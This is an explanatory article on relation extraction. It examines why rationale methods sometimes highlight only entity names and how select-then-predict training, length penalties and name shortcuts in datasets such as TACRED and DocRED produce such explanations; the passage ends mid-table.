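# Explanations that cite only entity names in relation extraction, and how to detect them

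## Relation extraction and explanations made of quoted words

Relation extraction is the task of deciding which relation, if any, a text states between two given entities, such as a company and a person. It is part of information extraction, the branch of natural language processing that turns text into structured records. Its main use is filling knowledge graphs, which are large stores of facts in the form (SpaceX, founded by, Elon Musk) that search engines and question-answering systems use. Most relation extraction models today are neural networks, which output a label without a reason for it. A common remedy is to show the words in the text that led to the label. Sometimes those words are only the two names, "SpaceX" and "Elon Musk", which don't state a relation by themselves.

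### The task and its two main test collections

A relation extraction model takes a text, a subject and an object as input, and outputs a relation from a fixed list or "no relation". Some datasets also supply entity types, such as person or city. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017) define the task formally for single sentences in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*. A sentence is a sequence of words x₁, …, xₙ, the subject and object are two non-overlapping runs of consecutive words, and the model must predict which relation r from a set R holds between them, or that none does. The order of the pair matters. For example, "founded by" holds from SpaceX to Elon Musk, but not from Elon Musk to SpaceX.

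The label "no relation" is harder to assign than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Baldwin declined further comment, and said JetBlue chief executive Dave Barger was unavailable", where the pair to classify is a person, "Baldwin", and a title, "chief executive". The title is Barger's, so the right output for Baldwin is "no relation".

The same two names can also appear in both kinds of sentence. *Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) contrasts "SpaceX was founded in 2002 by Elon Musk" with a sentence in which Musk answers reporters' questions at a SpaceX press conference. Only the first sentence states that Musk founded SpaceX. A model that outputs "founded by" for the second has made an error, even though the fact it outputs is correct.

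Researchers test models mostly on two collections. TACRED, which Zhang and colleagues built from newswire and web text, has 106,264 single-sentence instances. Each has one of 42 labels (41 relations plus "no relation"), and 79.5% are labeled "no relation". In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) re-annotated the whole set and judged 23.9% of the original labels wrong.

*DocRED* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2019) applies relation extraction to whole documents. Its annotators labelled 56,354 facts, covering 96 relations, in 5,053 Wikipedia documents. At least 40.7% of these facts can only be extracted by combining several sentences. The annotators also missed many facts. *Relation as a Prior* (2025), a paper on extraction with large language models, reports an average of 12.5 relation triples per training document in the original dataset and 28.1 in the relabelled version, Re-DocRED.

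In document-level relation extraction, the model receives a set of entities and decides which relations, if any, hold between each ordered pair. The document may mention the same entity many times in different words. Annotators had to label only relations that the document supports without outside knowledge. They also marked the sentences that support each relation, but not the individual words.

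### Rationales with and without relation words

A rationale, also called a highlight or highlight explanation, is the set of input words presented as the reason for a prediction. The modern use goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which requires a rationale to be a short, coherent piece of the text and to suffice by itself for nearly the same prediction as the full text. In the paper's example, a model that reads a beer review and predicts five stars for the beer's look should also pick out a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

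In relation extraction, the words to look for are relation words, the context words that state the relation. *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2022) asked annotators to identify these by finding the smallest set of words whose replacement would change the relation. In "person was born in city", for example, replacing "born in" with "moved to" changes it. Relation words can be very short. In one of the paper's sentences, about the deputy head of a department of a Chinese government commission, the explanation for the link between the department and the commission is only "of the".

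For the two SpaceX sentences, the possibilities look like this:

| Sentence | Names-only rationale | Rationale that includes the connecting words |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX was founded in 2002 by Elon Musk | SpaceX, Elon Musk | SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk |
| Elon Musk answers reporters' questions at a SpaceX press conference | Elon Musk, SpaceX | Elon Musk answers questions at a SpaceX press conference |

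The names-only column holds the same words in both rows, although the correct outputs differ, so anything in it that justified "founded by" for the first sentence would justify it equally for the second. The right-hand column does distinguish the two rows. The second row needs a looser reading of "relation words" because its sentence states no relation from the list. The best available rationale is the text that actually connects the names, which is about a press conference. Explaining an absence is awkward in general, and in four out of five TACRED instances the relation is absent.

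A rationale can reasonably include the entity names, because the question is about a particular pair. Without the names, "was founded by" doesn't show who founded what. In the JetBlue sentence, "chief executive" alone would not show whether the title belongs to Barger or Baldwin.

*Explaining Relation Classification Models with Semantic Extents* (Klöser, Büsgen and colleagues, 2023) includes the two names in its definition of sufficient evidence. The procedure starts with the names alone. The evidence is insufficient if a reader could add a word that produces a different relation without making the words already there matter less. The paper's example is a sentence about a man who had previously worked at NBC Entertainment. "He NBC Entertainment" fails because "He visits NBC Entertainment" would express a location instead of a job. Adding "at" is still not enough, but "He works at NBC Entertainment"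 passes.

By the same test, "SpaceX Elon Musk" fails because the full text might say that SpaceX thanked Musk. "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk" passes, although a "not" left out of the quoted words could still reverse the meaning. Klöser and colleagues could ignore negation because they assumed that one of the listed relations always holds. That assumption fails when the labels include "no relation", as in TACRED, so a good rationale must then include any "not" in the text.

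Names also carry information that the context lacks. Peng and colleagues cite a TACRED sentence about a woman who moved to Camp Hope, Iraq. Without the word "Iraq", the sentence doesn't show whether the label should be country of residence or state of residence. A name usually also reveals the entity type, which can sharply narrow the possible relations. *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data* (2020) points out that only one of TACRED's 41 relations joins a person and a religion. This partly explains why names predict relations as well as they do.

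In document-level relation extraction, a good rationale may need to include a third name. One DocRED document, about a Swedish orchestra, supports the fact that the country of Riddarhuset is Sweden. One sentence places Riddarhuset in Stockholm, and another identifies Stockholm as the capital of Sweden. "Stockholm" is neither the subnor the object of this relation, so it counts as a context word, and a rationale without it loses the link between Riddarhuset and Sweden. The problem with a names-only rationale is therefore that it leaves out the relation words.

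### Two ways to obtain a rationale

Some models produce the rationale on the way to the prediction. A select-then-predict model has two parts, a selector that picks words and a predictor that answers from the picked words. Jacovi and Goldberg, in a second-look paper on such models, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), write the whole as

m(x) = predictor(selector(x) applied to x)

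where x is the input text. The selector outputs a mask with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to drop, and applying the mask to x deletes the dropped words. The first SpaceX sentence has eight words. The mask 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 passes "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk" to the predictor, and 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 passes only "SpaceX Elon Musk". In either case the predictor receives nothing else, and the kept words are the rationale.

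Training such a model does not require anyone to mark rationales. Lei and colleagues trained both parts together on a cost with three terms:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words kept) + λ₂ × (number of switches between kept and dropped)

The second term favours short rationales and the third favours unbroken phrases over scattered words; λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. *Think Rationally about What You See* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) also favours short, unbroken rationales in relation extraction, using a trainable mask over the words of the sentence and only the relation label as supervision.

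Tang and Surdeanu added a little supervision from hand-written extraction rules, about seven per relation on TACRED. They treated the words in each rule as a marked rationale for the sentences that the rule matches. The predictor always receives the subject and the object, with each name replaced by its entity type, and the selector chooses only among the context words.

Attribution methods instead start from a finished model and score each input word by its influence on the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts these methods into families. Perturbation methods delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Surrogate methods such as LIME fit a simple model that approximates the original model's behaviour near a single input, while Shapley methods estimate what a word adds across many combinations of the other words.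 There are also gradient methods, and some researchers use a network's attention weights as a measure of importance, though the reliability of this is disputed.

Chen, Chen and Zhou (2023), in *Did the Models Understand Documents?*, applied a gradient method, integrated gradients, to models already trained on DocRED. It gives the i-th coordinate of the input the score

gᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

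Here F is the model's output for the relation, x is the text as a sequence of word vectors, and x′ is a neutral reference input, here all zeros. The method moves from x′ to x in small steps, as α goes from 0 to 1, and measures how strongly the output responds to the coordinate at each step. It adds up these responses and multiplies the total by the coordinate's change from x′ to x. The words' scores add up to the difference between F(x) and F(x′).

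Turning word scores into a rationale requires a cut-off, and the choice can determine whether a names-only rationale shows up. Chen and colleagues looked at the five highest-scoring words, including names. When Tang and Surdeanu compared attribution methods with the words people had marked, they kept the top three on TACRED and excluded the words of the subject and object. That exclusion is fair for their comparison, but under it the rationale for a model that relied entirely on names would still consist of three context words.

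### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model relied on, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and imagined a system to illustrate the difference. It highlights random content words in the input as "important" when the model is right, and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, even though every explanation misstates how the model reached its output.

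A names-only rationale is a poor justification of the label, but it may be the best available report on the model, as the SpaceX pair shows. Suppose a model outputs "founded by" for any text containing both names. It labels the first sentence correctly. An explanation that quotes "SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk" would satisfy nearly everyone, but it would be a false account of how the model chose the label. An explanation that quotes only the names would look useless, yet it would be accurate. The model also outputs "founded by" for the press-conference sentence, and a user who had seen the names-only rationale for the first sentence would have had some warning of the error.

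Nobody can therefore establish that a rationale is faithful by judging it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg state as a rule that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, accordingly scores faithfulness separately from agreement with those rationales.

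Researchers have usually accepted a select-then-predict rationale as faithful because the predictor provably sees only the rationale. But the selector has read the whole text, and such models can fail in ways this guarantee does not cover. Attribution scores lack even that guarantee. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since it simplifies what it explains, and would rather measure how faithful it is. Sun found that highlighted words can score well on faithfulness tests and still be poor indicators of whether a language model used the context it was given.

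The plausibility of an explanation depends on what the reader already knows. Chen and colleagues describe how, when a document mentions "Obama" and "the US" in different sentences, human annotators tend to label the pair "president of" even if the text doesn't support it. A rationale consisting of only the two names would look convincing to a reader with the same habit.

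## Why entity names alone often predict the relation

A model can guess "president of" from "Obama" and "the US" just as annotators do. It can use the types of the two entities, the labels that came with these names in the training data, and facts that a language model stored during pretraining, its initial training on general text. Types are legitimate evidence because they rule out relations that couldn't hold in any text. Remembered labels and stored facts favour one possible relation over others, just as strongly when the text describes a different one. A model that relies on them is using a name shortcut, which means it predicts the relation from the names regardless of the context.

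### Types, label frequencies and stored facts

Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026), in *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, used entity types to narrow the choice of relations. Before asking a language model whether a relation holds, they asked it whether the two entities had types that the relation allows. This check discarded 86% of the candidate relations and improved the scores, but it does not establish whether the text states any of the remaining relations.

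Training also teaches a model how often each name came with each label. In *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that has mostly seen "Switzerland" as the object of "countries of residence". It may then output this relation for a sentence that doesn't mention where anyone lives. A test set from the same collection as the training data usually has similar frequencies, so ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem.

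Pretraining can teach a model facts about entity pairs that never occur in the labelled data. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of such facts in which a model fills in a blank in a statement without any supporting text. BERT-large, a language model from 2018, did best of the six models in the original test. Models access these facts mainly through names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes pretraining on text in which placeholders replace most names. This limits the facts a model can learn because most factual statements depend on at least one name.

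The line between a type and a fact isn't sharp. Assigning the type "country" to Iraq already takes some knowledge of the world.

### Five input formats on TACRED

Peng and colleagues trained and tested three models on five versions of TACRED to separate the effect of entity types from that of the other information in names. The first model is a CNN, a convolutional network without language-model pretraining. The second is a smaller version of BERT, the pretrained language model mentioned earlier. The third, MTB ("matching the blanks"), is BERT with extra pretraining on pairs of sentences in which placeholders often replace the names. The table shows the SpaceX sentence as it would appear in each format, and the models' scores on the TACRED test set.

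| Format | Input for the SpaceX sentence | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and names | SpaceX was founded in 2002 by Elon Musk | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.691 |
| Context and types | ORGANIZATION was founded in 2002 by PERSON | 0.591 | 0.686 | 0.696 |
| Context only | SUBJECT was founded in 2002 by OBJECT | 0.441 | 0.570 | 0.581 |
| Names only | SpaceX, Elon Musk | 0.434 | 0.466 | 0.433 |
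| Types only | ORGANIZATION, PERSON | 0.295 | 0.277 | 0.304 |

The scores are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predicted relations that are correct) and recall (the share of the labelled relations that the model finds). F1 is low if either is low. "No relation" doesn't count as a relation here, so a model that always outputs it scores zero.

Given only the names, BERT reaches about two-thirds of its score with the full sentence. But when the context is available, the names seem to add little beyond their types. BERT's score drops by 0.113 when the placeholders SUBJECT and OBJECT replace the names, but does not drop when entity types replace them. With types, BERT also correctly classified 95.7% of the items it had classified correctly with names. The CNN improved with types, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its tendency to overfit the names.

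Later experiments complicate this result. LUKE is a language model pretrained on entities as well as words. On TACRED, masking the names lowered its score by only 0.4 points out of 100 in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but by 7.5 points in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025). Even for the same model and collection, how much the model uses a name beyond its type therefore seems to depend on the details of training.

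Without the context, BERT scores 0.466 from entity names but only 0.277 from entity types. TACRED's types are coarse, which may account for part of the gap. "Duke University" and "Microsoft" are both organizations, but only Duke is a likely answer to where someone studied. Label frequencies and stored facts could account for the rest. Stored facts probably contributed little, since the CNN had no language-model pretraining and still scored 0.434 from names alone, about the same as MTB.

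Label frequencies in the training set can lead a model that sees entity names to predict a relation the sentence doesn't state, or to miss one it does. One sentence states that a woman "was born in Washington state", but BERT with names output state of residence, the only relation that "Washington" had appeared with in training. In another sentence, Bank of America acquires Countrywide Financial, but the same model output "no relation", the only label that "Bank of America Corp." had in training. BERT with types avoided both errors.

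Types alone can also mislead. BERT with types output "children" for the pair "Natalie Hagemo" and "she" in a sentence about Hagemo giving birth to her daughter. Both expressions refer to Hagemo, but the placeholder PERSON had replaced each of them. BERT with types also failed to identify "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" as the same boy, which is easy to see from the shared first name. Comparing the words in two names is a fair use of them, and it doesn't depend on types, remembered labels or stored facts.

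Peng and colleagues then looked at what goes wrong when a model sees no names at all. They took errors that BERT made with context only and not with the full sentence, drew a 10% sample, set aside mislabelled items and sorted the rest by hand:

- In 42%, the context states the relation clearly and the model missed it. One example describes Jacinto Suarez as "Nicaraguan deputy to the Central American Parliament".
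- In 31%, even a person couldn't tell the relation without the names. In a sentence about "the leader of the Baptist group, Laura Silsby", the label is religion, and hiding "Baptist" removes the only clue.
- In 27%, hiding the names makes the sentence ambiguous, as with the woman who moved to Camp Hope, Iraq.

The model with the full sentence got the 42% right but couldn't identify the relation from the context alone, so it may have guessed from the names. However, the placeholders SUBJECT and OBJECT also hide the entity types, which may be all the model was missing. "Deputy to", for example, is easier to interpret if one side is known to be an organization and the other a person. The near-identical scores with names and with types suggest that the missing types explain many of the 42%, but Peng and colleagues don't report how many of these sentences the model with types got right.

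Each score comes from a separately trained model, so 0.466 measures how well TACRED's names predict its labels, not how much the model with the full sentence relies on them. Removing the context from the input of an already trained model comes closer to measuring that reliance. When Wang and colleagues did this, over half the predictions stayed the same for the three relations they show.

The share that names can predict varies between collections. With all the training data, BERT scored as follows, with accuracy for Wiki80 and F1 for the others:

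| Collection | Context and names | Context only | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 0.683 | 0.570 | 0.466 |
| SemEval | 0.871 | 0.798 | 0.677 |
| Wiki80 | 0.913 | 0.810 | 0.781 |
| ChemProt | 0.792 | 0.777 | 0.463 |

Wiki80 has no "no relation" label, so models don't have to decide whether a relation exists, which is the decision names help with least. SemEval pairs ordinary nouns, so its high names-only score must come mostly from word meanings, not facts about famous people. ChemProt covers chemicals and proteins, with nearly the same types for every pair, and hiding the names lowers BERT's score by only 0.015. This fits the view that names help mainly by revealing types.

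Models also learn to use names sooner than context. With 1% of TACRED's training data, roughly 680 sentences, BERT scored 0.220 from names only, 0.167 from context only and 0.211 from both. With 10%, its names-only score was 0.433, already close to the final 0.466, while its context-only score was 0.446, still far below its final level.

### How the data create the shortcut

Whether a name shortcut pays off depends on the data. Write e for the pair of names, c for the context words and r for the relation. The shortcut works on a test set if, for most items,

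P(r | e) ≈ P(r | e, c)

Someone who already knows the entity names learns little more about the relation label from the context. The shortcut fails on text where the names and context disagree. P(r | e) is still high there for the usual relation, but P(r | e, c) is close to zero. Both conditions matter, because ignoring the context would do no harm if it agreed with the names in every text.

The invented counts below illustrate this with 100 sentences that mention SpaceX and Elon Musk, first in a test set that resembles the training data and then in later news.

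| | Test set | Later news |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences stating that Musk founded SpaceX | 90 | 20 |
| Sentences stating no listed relation | 10 | 80 |
| P("founded by" given the names) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Correct answers if a model always outputs "founded by" | 90 | 20 |
| Correct answers if a model reads the context but misreads 15% of sentences | 85 | 85 |

Given both the names and the context, the probability of "founded by" is 1 for sentences in the first row and 0 for those in the second. On the test set, 0.90 is close enough to 1 that a model using only the names beats one that reads the context imperfectly, so anyone who compared the two only on that set would choose the wrong model. Training also favors the shortcut early on, because a model that still reads context badly improves faster by using the names.

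Distant supervision goes further and makes the two probabilities equal by construction. This method saves the cost of human annotation by taking facts from a database, finding sentences that mention both entities of a fact, and giving each sentence the relation from the database. The label is then a function of the pair:

r = database(e)

If the database holds one relation for a pair, every sentence with that pair gets the same label, so the context can't help predict it. In the invented example, all 100 test sentences would be labelled "founded by", including any about press conferences. The shortcut would score 100, while a perfect reader would score only 90 on these sentences and 20 on the later news, labelled the same way.

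Real collections contain labels that their sentences don't support. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues, 2025) examines the NYT collection, whose creators matched New York Times articles with the database Freebase. One sentence reports that Henryk Tomaszewski "died on Sunday at his home in Warsaw", but its label is place of birth. Another has a nationality label for Enrique Krause but doesn't state his nationality. A model can only learn to produce these labels from the names or from some other accidental pattern in the collection.

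Arzt and colleagues also measured what happens when models trained on such labels meet other data. They used LLaMA 3.1 8B, an open language model, and a revised version of TACRED. The scores are F1 averaged over six relations that both collections share:

| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Tested on NYT | Tested on revised TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| Without training examples | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned on NYT | 0.87 | 0.45 |
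| Fine-tuned on revised TACRED | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Training on NYT nearly tripled the model's score on NYT but made it worse than an untrained model on the human-labelled data. Arzt and colleagues attribute this to the database labels, and the untrained model's low score on NYT fits that explanation. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entity names. The model trained on NYT also output "none" too often on other data, which could be because the datasets define "no relation" differently.

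Human annotation weakens the link between names and labels but doesn't remove it. Annotators use their own knowledge, as in the "president of" case. In the revised TACRED, "Gross was sent to Cuba as a spy" counts as evidence of where Gross lived, though the sentence only implies it. Other labels depend on whether "New York" means the city or the state. Such judgements are partly reasonable, but they let an annotator add a relation that the text doesn't state.

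Even perfect annotation would leave some accidental patterns. About 21,800 of TACRED's sentences have a relation, spread over 41 labels, so many names appear only a few times and with a single label. One such pattern involves "Bank of America". The choice of sources adds other patterns. Arzt and colleagues found that the religion relation in NYT mostly involves Islam. Well-known people, companies and places also recur across news articles, databases and pretraining text, so a model can learn the same association from several sources.

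### Recent measurements, including language models

Recent work still finds that trained models depend on names. In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) replaced names with others of the same type, and LUKE's F1 on TACRED fell from 70.8 to 44.4. When Mensah and colleagues made a similar change, F1 fell from 71.1 to 63.8 on TACRED, but only from 75.0 to 73.4 on REFinD, a collection of financial text. The size of the drop depends on the choice of new names and on the collection.

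Language models that receive instructions instead of task-specific training can't have learned label frequencies in the usual way, although their pretraining data may have included parts of the test collections. Chakma and colleagues tested two small ones, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, on names alone. The prompt gave a relation, its description, one example sentence and the new pair of names, and the model had to answer whether the relation held. There were five candidate relations per pair. The F1 scores, out of 100, were:

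| Collection | Gemma3-4B, names only | Qwen3-4B, names only | Qwen3-4B, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS-TACRED | 4.4 | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| FS-FewRel | 3.4 | 25.0 | 32.4 |
| FS-NYT29 | 30.7 | 50.7 | not reported |

All scores on the first two collections are low, partly because at least 95% of the pairs have none of the five relations. Without the sentence, Qwen3-4B still got about half of its FS-TACRED score and three-quarters of its FS-FewRel score. On FS-FewRel, removing the sentence raised its precision from 42% to 52% but lowered its recall from 26% to 17%. A model that answers yes only when it recognises a pair would be expected to show roughly this pattern.

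On FS-NYT29, Qwen3-4B found 64% of the labelled relations without reading any of the sentences. Chakma and colleagues attribute this to the many famous entity pairs that had probably appeared in its pretraining data, and they left the dataset out of their main experiments. Distant supervision probably helped too, because its labels come from a database and will match facts the model has stored even where the sentence doesn't support them. Stored facts are less useful on TACRED, because 17% of the subjects in its revised version are pronouns such as "she", which don't identify anyone without the sentence. Larger models generally store more facts, so their names-only scores are probably higher.

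In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) asked five open language models to choose between a relation, its inverse and an unrelated relation. One sentence mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and the options include "father" and "child". Entity types help little here because both are people, but a model could answer from stored facts about the Bohrs. To test the role of stored facts, Efeoglu and Paschke repeated the questions with invented names, such as "Devin Rodriguez" for Niels Bohr, and with placeholders such as XXX.

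On sentences from FewRel, the average score without relation descriptions fell from 42.5 with the real names to 39.6 with invented names and 37.7 with placeholders. Both differences were statistically significant. On TekGen, which is also based on Wikidata, the scores were 55.2, 55.0 and 52.8 respectively, and neither difference was significant at the 5% level. Replacing the names therefore has a small effect on average, at least when the models are given the sentence.

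Efeoglu and Paschke don't treat the drop in scores as proof of memorisation. Their software left some names unchanged, and a new name can alter the meaning, for example by giving a father a woman's name. A loss of stored facts also doesn't explain one result well. On one version of the FewRel questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 69.6 to 14.4 with invented names but only to 53.4 with placeholders, which reveal even less about who the people are.

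These tests used single sentences. Models may rely more on stored facts when the text is longer, as in the whole documents of *DocRED*. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports question-answering tests in which the text contradicted facts the models had stored. The models became steadily more likely to answer from those facts as the text grew longer.

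## How an explanation model comes to select only names

A select-then-predict model learns to keep the words that help it predict the correct label, and entity names alone are often enough. Training usually rewards correct labels and penalizes long selections, so relation words stay in the rationale only if they improve the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty for including them.

### How the selector learns

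In the method of Lei and colleagues, a training step goes like this:

1. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of staying in the rationale.
2. It draws a mask at random from these probabilities.
3. The predictor receives only the kept words and outputs an answer.
4. A cost function scores the result, and training adjusts both parts to lower the cost.

The objective for a mask z is the prediction error plus two penalties, λ₁ for each kept word and λ₂ for each switch between kept and dropped words.

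Lei and colleagues predicted beer ratings, so their prediction error was the squared difference between the predicted and true ratings. In relation extraction, the predictor chooses between labels, and the usual error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label.

The selector can't learn by ordinary gradient descent, because a word is either in or out and nothing changes gradually. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few masks per text and make the cheaper ones more likely. The gradient for the selector's parameters θ is the average, over these masks, of

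cost(z) × ∂ ln p(z | x) / ∂θ

The selector thus gets one number for a whole mask, which doesn't show which of the kept words helped. The 2022 survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* describes a later version by Bastings and colleagues that replaces this sampling estimate with a smoother one and performs better.

The method worked well on beer reviews. For the look of the beer, 96% of the selected words came from sentences about that aspect, compared with 81% for an attention model. But Lei and colleagues had first weakened a shortcut in the data by training on a subset of reviews in which the ratings for different aspects agreed less. People who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste too, so a model can predict one rating from words about another. Names are a similar shortcut in relation extraction, and the standard datasets still contain it.

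### What three relation words are worth

Suppose that the predictor gives "founded by" a probability of 0.90 when it sees only "SpaceX Elon Musk", and 0.97 when it also sees "was founded by". These numbers are invented. The prediction error is −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.105 with the names alone and −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.030 with the phrase added. The three relation words save about 0.075, or 0.025 each. If λ₁ is above 0.025, they cost more than they save:

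| Rationale | Prediction error | Words kept | Total cost at λ₁ = 0.01 | Total cost at λ₁ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Elon Musk | 0.105 | 3 | 0.135 | 0.195 |
| SpaceX was founded by Elon Musk | 0.030 | 6 | 0.090 | 0.210 |

At λ₁ = 0.03, the names-only rationale is the better of the two, even though no part of the model has malfunctioned and the predictor processes the phrase correctly and predicts better with it.

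The assumed 0.90 is high, but names are often enough. Models can classify over half of TACRED's instances correctly from the names alone, according to a finding that He and colleagues cite. Lei and colleagues set the penalty λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 for beer reviews and between 0.008 and 0.015 for finding similar questions. These ranges do not carry over to relation extraction, because a suitable λ₁ depends on the scale of the prediction error and the length of the text.

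The table leaves out λ₂, the penalty on switches between kept and dropped words, because both masks have two switches. When other masks are compared, this penalty helps keep relation words that lie between two close names but works against those further away. Keeping the whole SpaceX sentence, including "in 2002", involves no switches. If λ₂ is twice λ₁, as in the beer experiments, the full sentence has a penalty of 8λ₁ and the names alone have 7λ₁, so the names-only rationale beats the full sentence only if λ₁ exceeds 0.075. In a longer sentence, where the relation phrase stands apart from both names, keeping the phrase adds three words and two switches, or 7λ₁. The names alone then win once λ₁ exceeds about 0.011.

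A single relation word may also provide most of the full phrase's increase in probability. If "founded" alone raised the probability to 0.96, it would reduce the loss by about 0.065 while adding only one word, so the selector would keep it at penalties that rule out the full phrase.

In the sentence about the press conference, however, the correct label is "no relation", and a predictor that receives only the names gives it a probability of at most 0.10, an error of at least 2.30. Context words that raise this probability to 0.97 reduce the error by more than 2.2, which outweighs the penalty for selecting many words. Since the selector reads the whole text, it can learn to add context where the names mislead and to keep only the names where they give the right label. The predictor then receives names without context mostly from sentences labelled "founded by", so its probability for that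 label can rise above 0.90, and adding the relation words reduces the error even less. At that point the selection itself has begun to reveal the label, much as the selector in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) used colour words as a code for positive and negative reviews.

### Rationales with a word budget

A length penalty is hard to tune, since the same λ₁ can produce very different rationale lengths. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, let the user choose the share of the text to keep, π. Their loss is

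loss = −ln p(label | kept text) + β Σⱼ KL( p(mⱼ | x) ‖ π )

Here mⱼ indicates whether the selector keeps unit j, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selector's probability of keeping that unit is from π. The name comes from information theory. The kept text is a narrow channel that should carry much information about the label and little about the rest of the input.

This still puts a price on every unit. If the selector is certain to keep a unit, the KL term is ln(1/π), and if it is certain to drop it, the term is ln(1/(1 − π)). Keeping the unit therefore costs an extra

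β × ln((1 − π) / π)

With π = 0.1 this is about 2.2β, so in the SpaceX example the names-only rationale would score better once β exceeds 0.011. With π = 0.4, β would have to exceed 0.062. The penalty is the same for a name, a relation word or a comma.

At test time the model keeps the highest-scoring fraction π of the text, however hard the case is. For the SpaceX sentence, π = 0.4 would keep three words, exactly enough for the names. Paranjape and colleagues instead select whole sentences. Such a model can't return bare names, but it can return a sentence that mentions both entities and doesn't describe their relation. Mensah and colleagues apply a bottleneck to the entity information itself, which can train models not to rely on the name shortcut.

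Hu and colleagues designed their method, RE², for relation extraction, and names have a special place in it. Each word gets the score

sᵢ = xᵢ · (x_subject + x_object)

where the x's are word vectors from BERT. The score is high for words whose vectors resemble those of the two entities. A name's own vector is part of the sum, which probably gives names a head start. The selector then looks for the mask that maximises

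Σ mᵢ sᵢ + Σ mᵢ mᵢ₊₁ rᵢ,ᵢ₊₁

with a cap on the number of kept words. The second sum adds a bonus r whenever two neighbouring words both stay in. Training uses only the error on the relation label, so a relation word has to earn its place by resembling the entities, standing next to a kept word or helping the prediction.

Hu and colleagues report that 89% of the rationales contain both entities and 97% contain at least one, but they don't report how many contain relation words. Most probably do, because the best-performing cap allowed rationales to include up to 60% of the sentence, which leaves room for much more than two names. People who saw only the rationales also labelled TACRED relations slightly better than people who saw the full sentences (F1 of 89.3 against 87.6), though they too could have guessed some labels from the names.

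The differences in F1 between selectors are too small to show much about which words each one kept. RE² raised a strong model's F1 on TACRED from 73.3 to 74.2, an information-bottleneck selector raised it to 73.6, and the selector of Bastings and colleagues raised it to 73.5.

### Predictors that already have the names

Paranjape and colleagues never mask the question in question answering, since the model can't answer without it. In relation extraction, the pair of entities serves as the question, so it is natural to exempt it from masking too. The predictor in RE² always receives the two entities alongside the rationale. Tang and Surdeanu, to their knowledge the first to adapt Lei and colleagues' method to relation extraction, used it as a comparison for their own model. Their adaptation also always gives the predictor the two entities, but with entity types in place of the names.

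A beer-review model that keeps no words has no text to base its prediction on, so its prediction error is high and training moves it away from that solution. But a relation model whose predictor always receives the names still has "SpaceX" and "Elon Musk" when it keeps no words, and in the invented example it still gives the right label a probability of 90%. The three relation words again reduce the prediction error by 0.075, so the limit for λ₁ is again 0.025, and above that limit the best selection is empty. The user then sees either no highlighted words or only the names.

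Empty selections also arise by accident. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, list selecting no words or all words among the common failures of such models. They attribute this to length and continuity penalties that outweigh the weak signal from sampled masks. When the entities are exempt, this failure hurts accuracy less and is easier to miss.

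An empty selection may also suffice in Tang and Surdeanu's adapted model, even though entity types replace the names in its input. Its encoder, SpanBERT, processes the full sentence before the mask is applied. The vectors for the placeholders ORGANIZATION and PERSON can therefore already contain information from "was founded by", so selecting those words may add little or nothing.

In RE², exempting the entities made almost no difference, as F1 fell by only about 0.1 without the extra copy. This fits the finding that the selector nearly always picked the names anyway.

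### Predictors that learn the names first

The worked example assumed that the predictor can use relation words in its input, which may be false early in training. Peng and colleagues found that BERT learned to use names from fewer examples than it needed for context. Suppose the selector starts out by keeping mostly names, and the predictor adapts to them. The predictor then outputs 0.90 with or without "was founded by", because it has never learned what the phrase means. Keeping the phrase doesn't lower the prediction loss, so any positive λ₁ is enough to make the selector remove it, and the predictor never gets to learn it.

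*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyses this trap, which it calls interlocking, as a game between two players with a shared interest. Its example has an informative and a less informative sentence. With relation words and names in their place, the payoffs (losses with a minus sign) are:

| | Predictor fitted to relation words | Predictor fitted to names |
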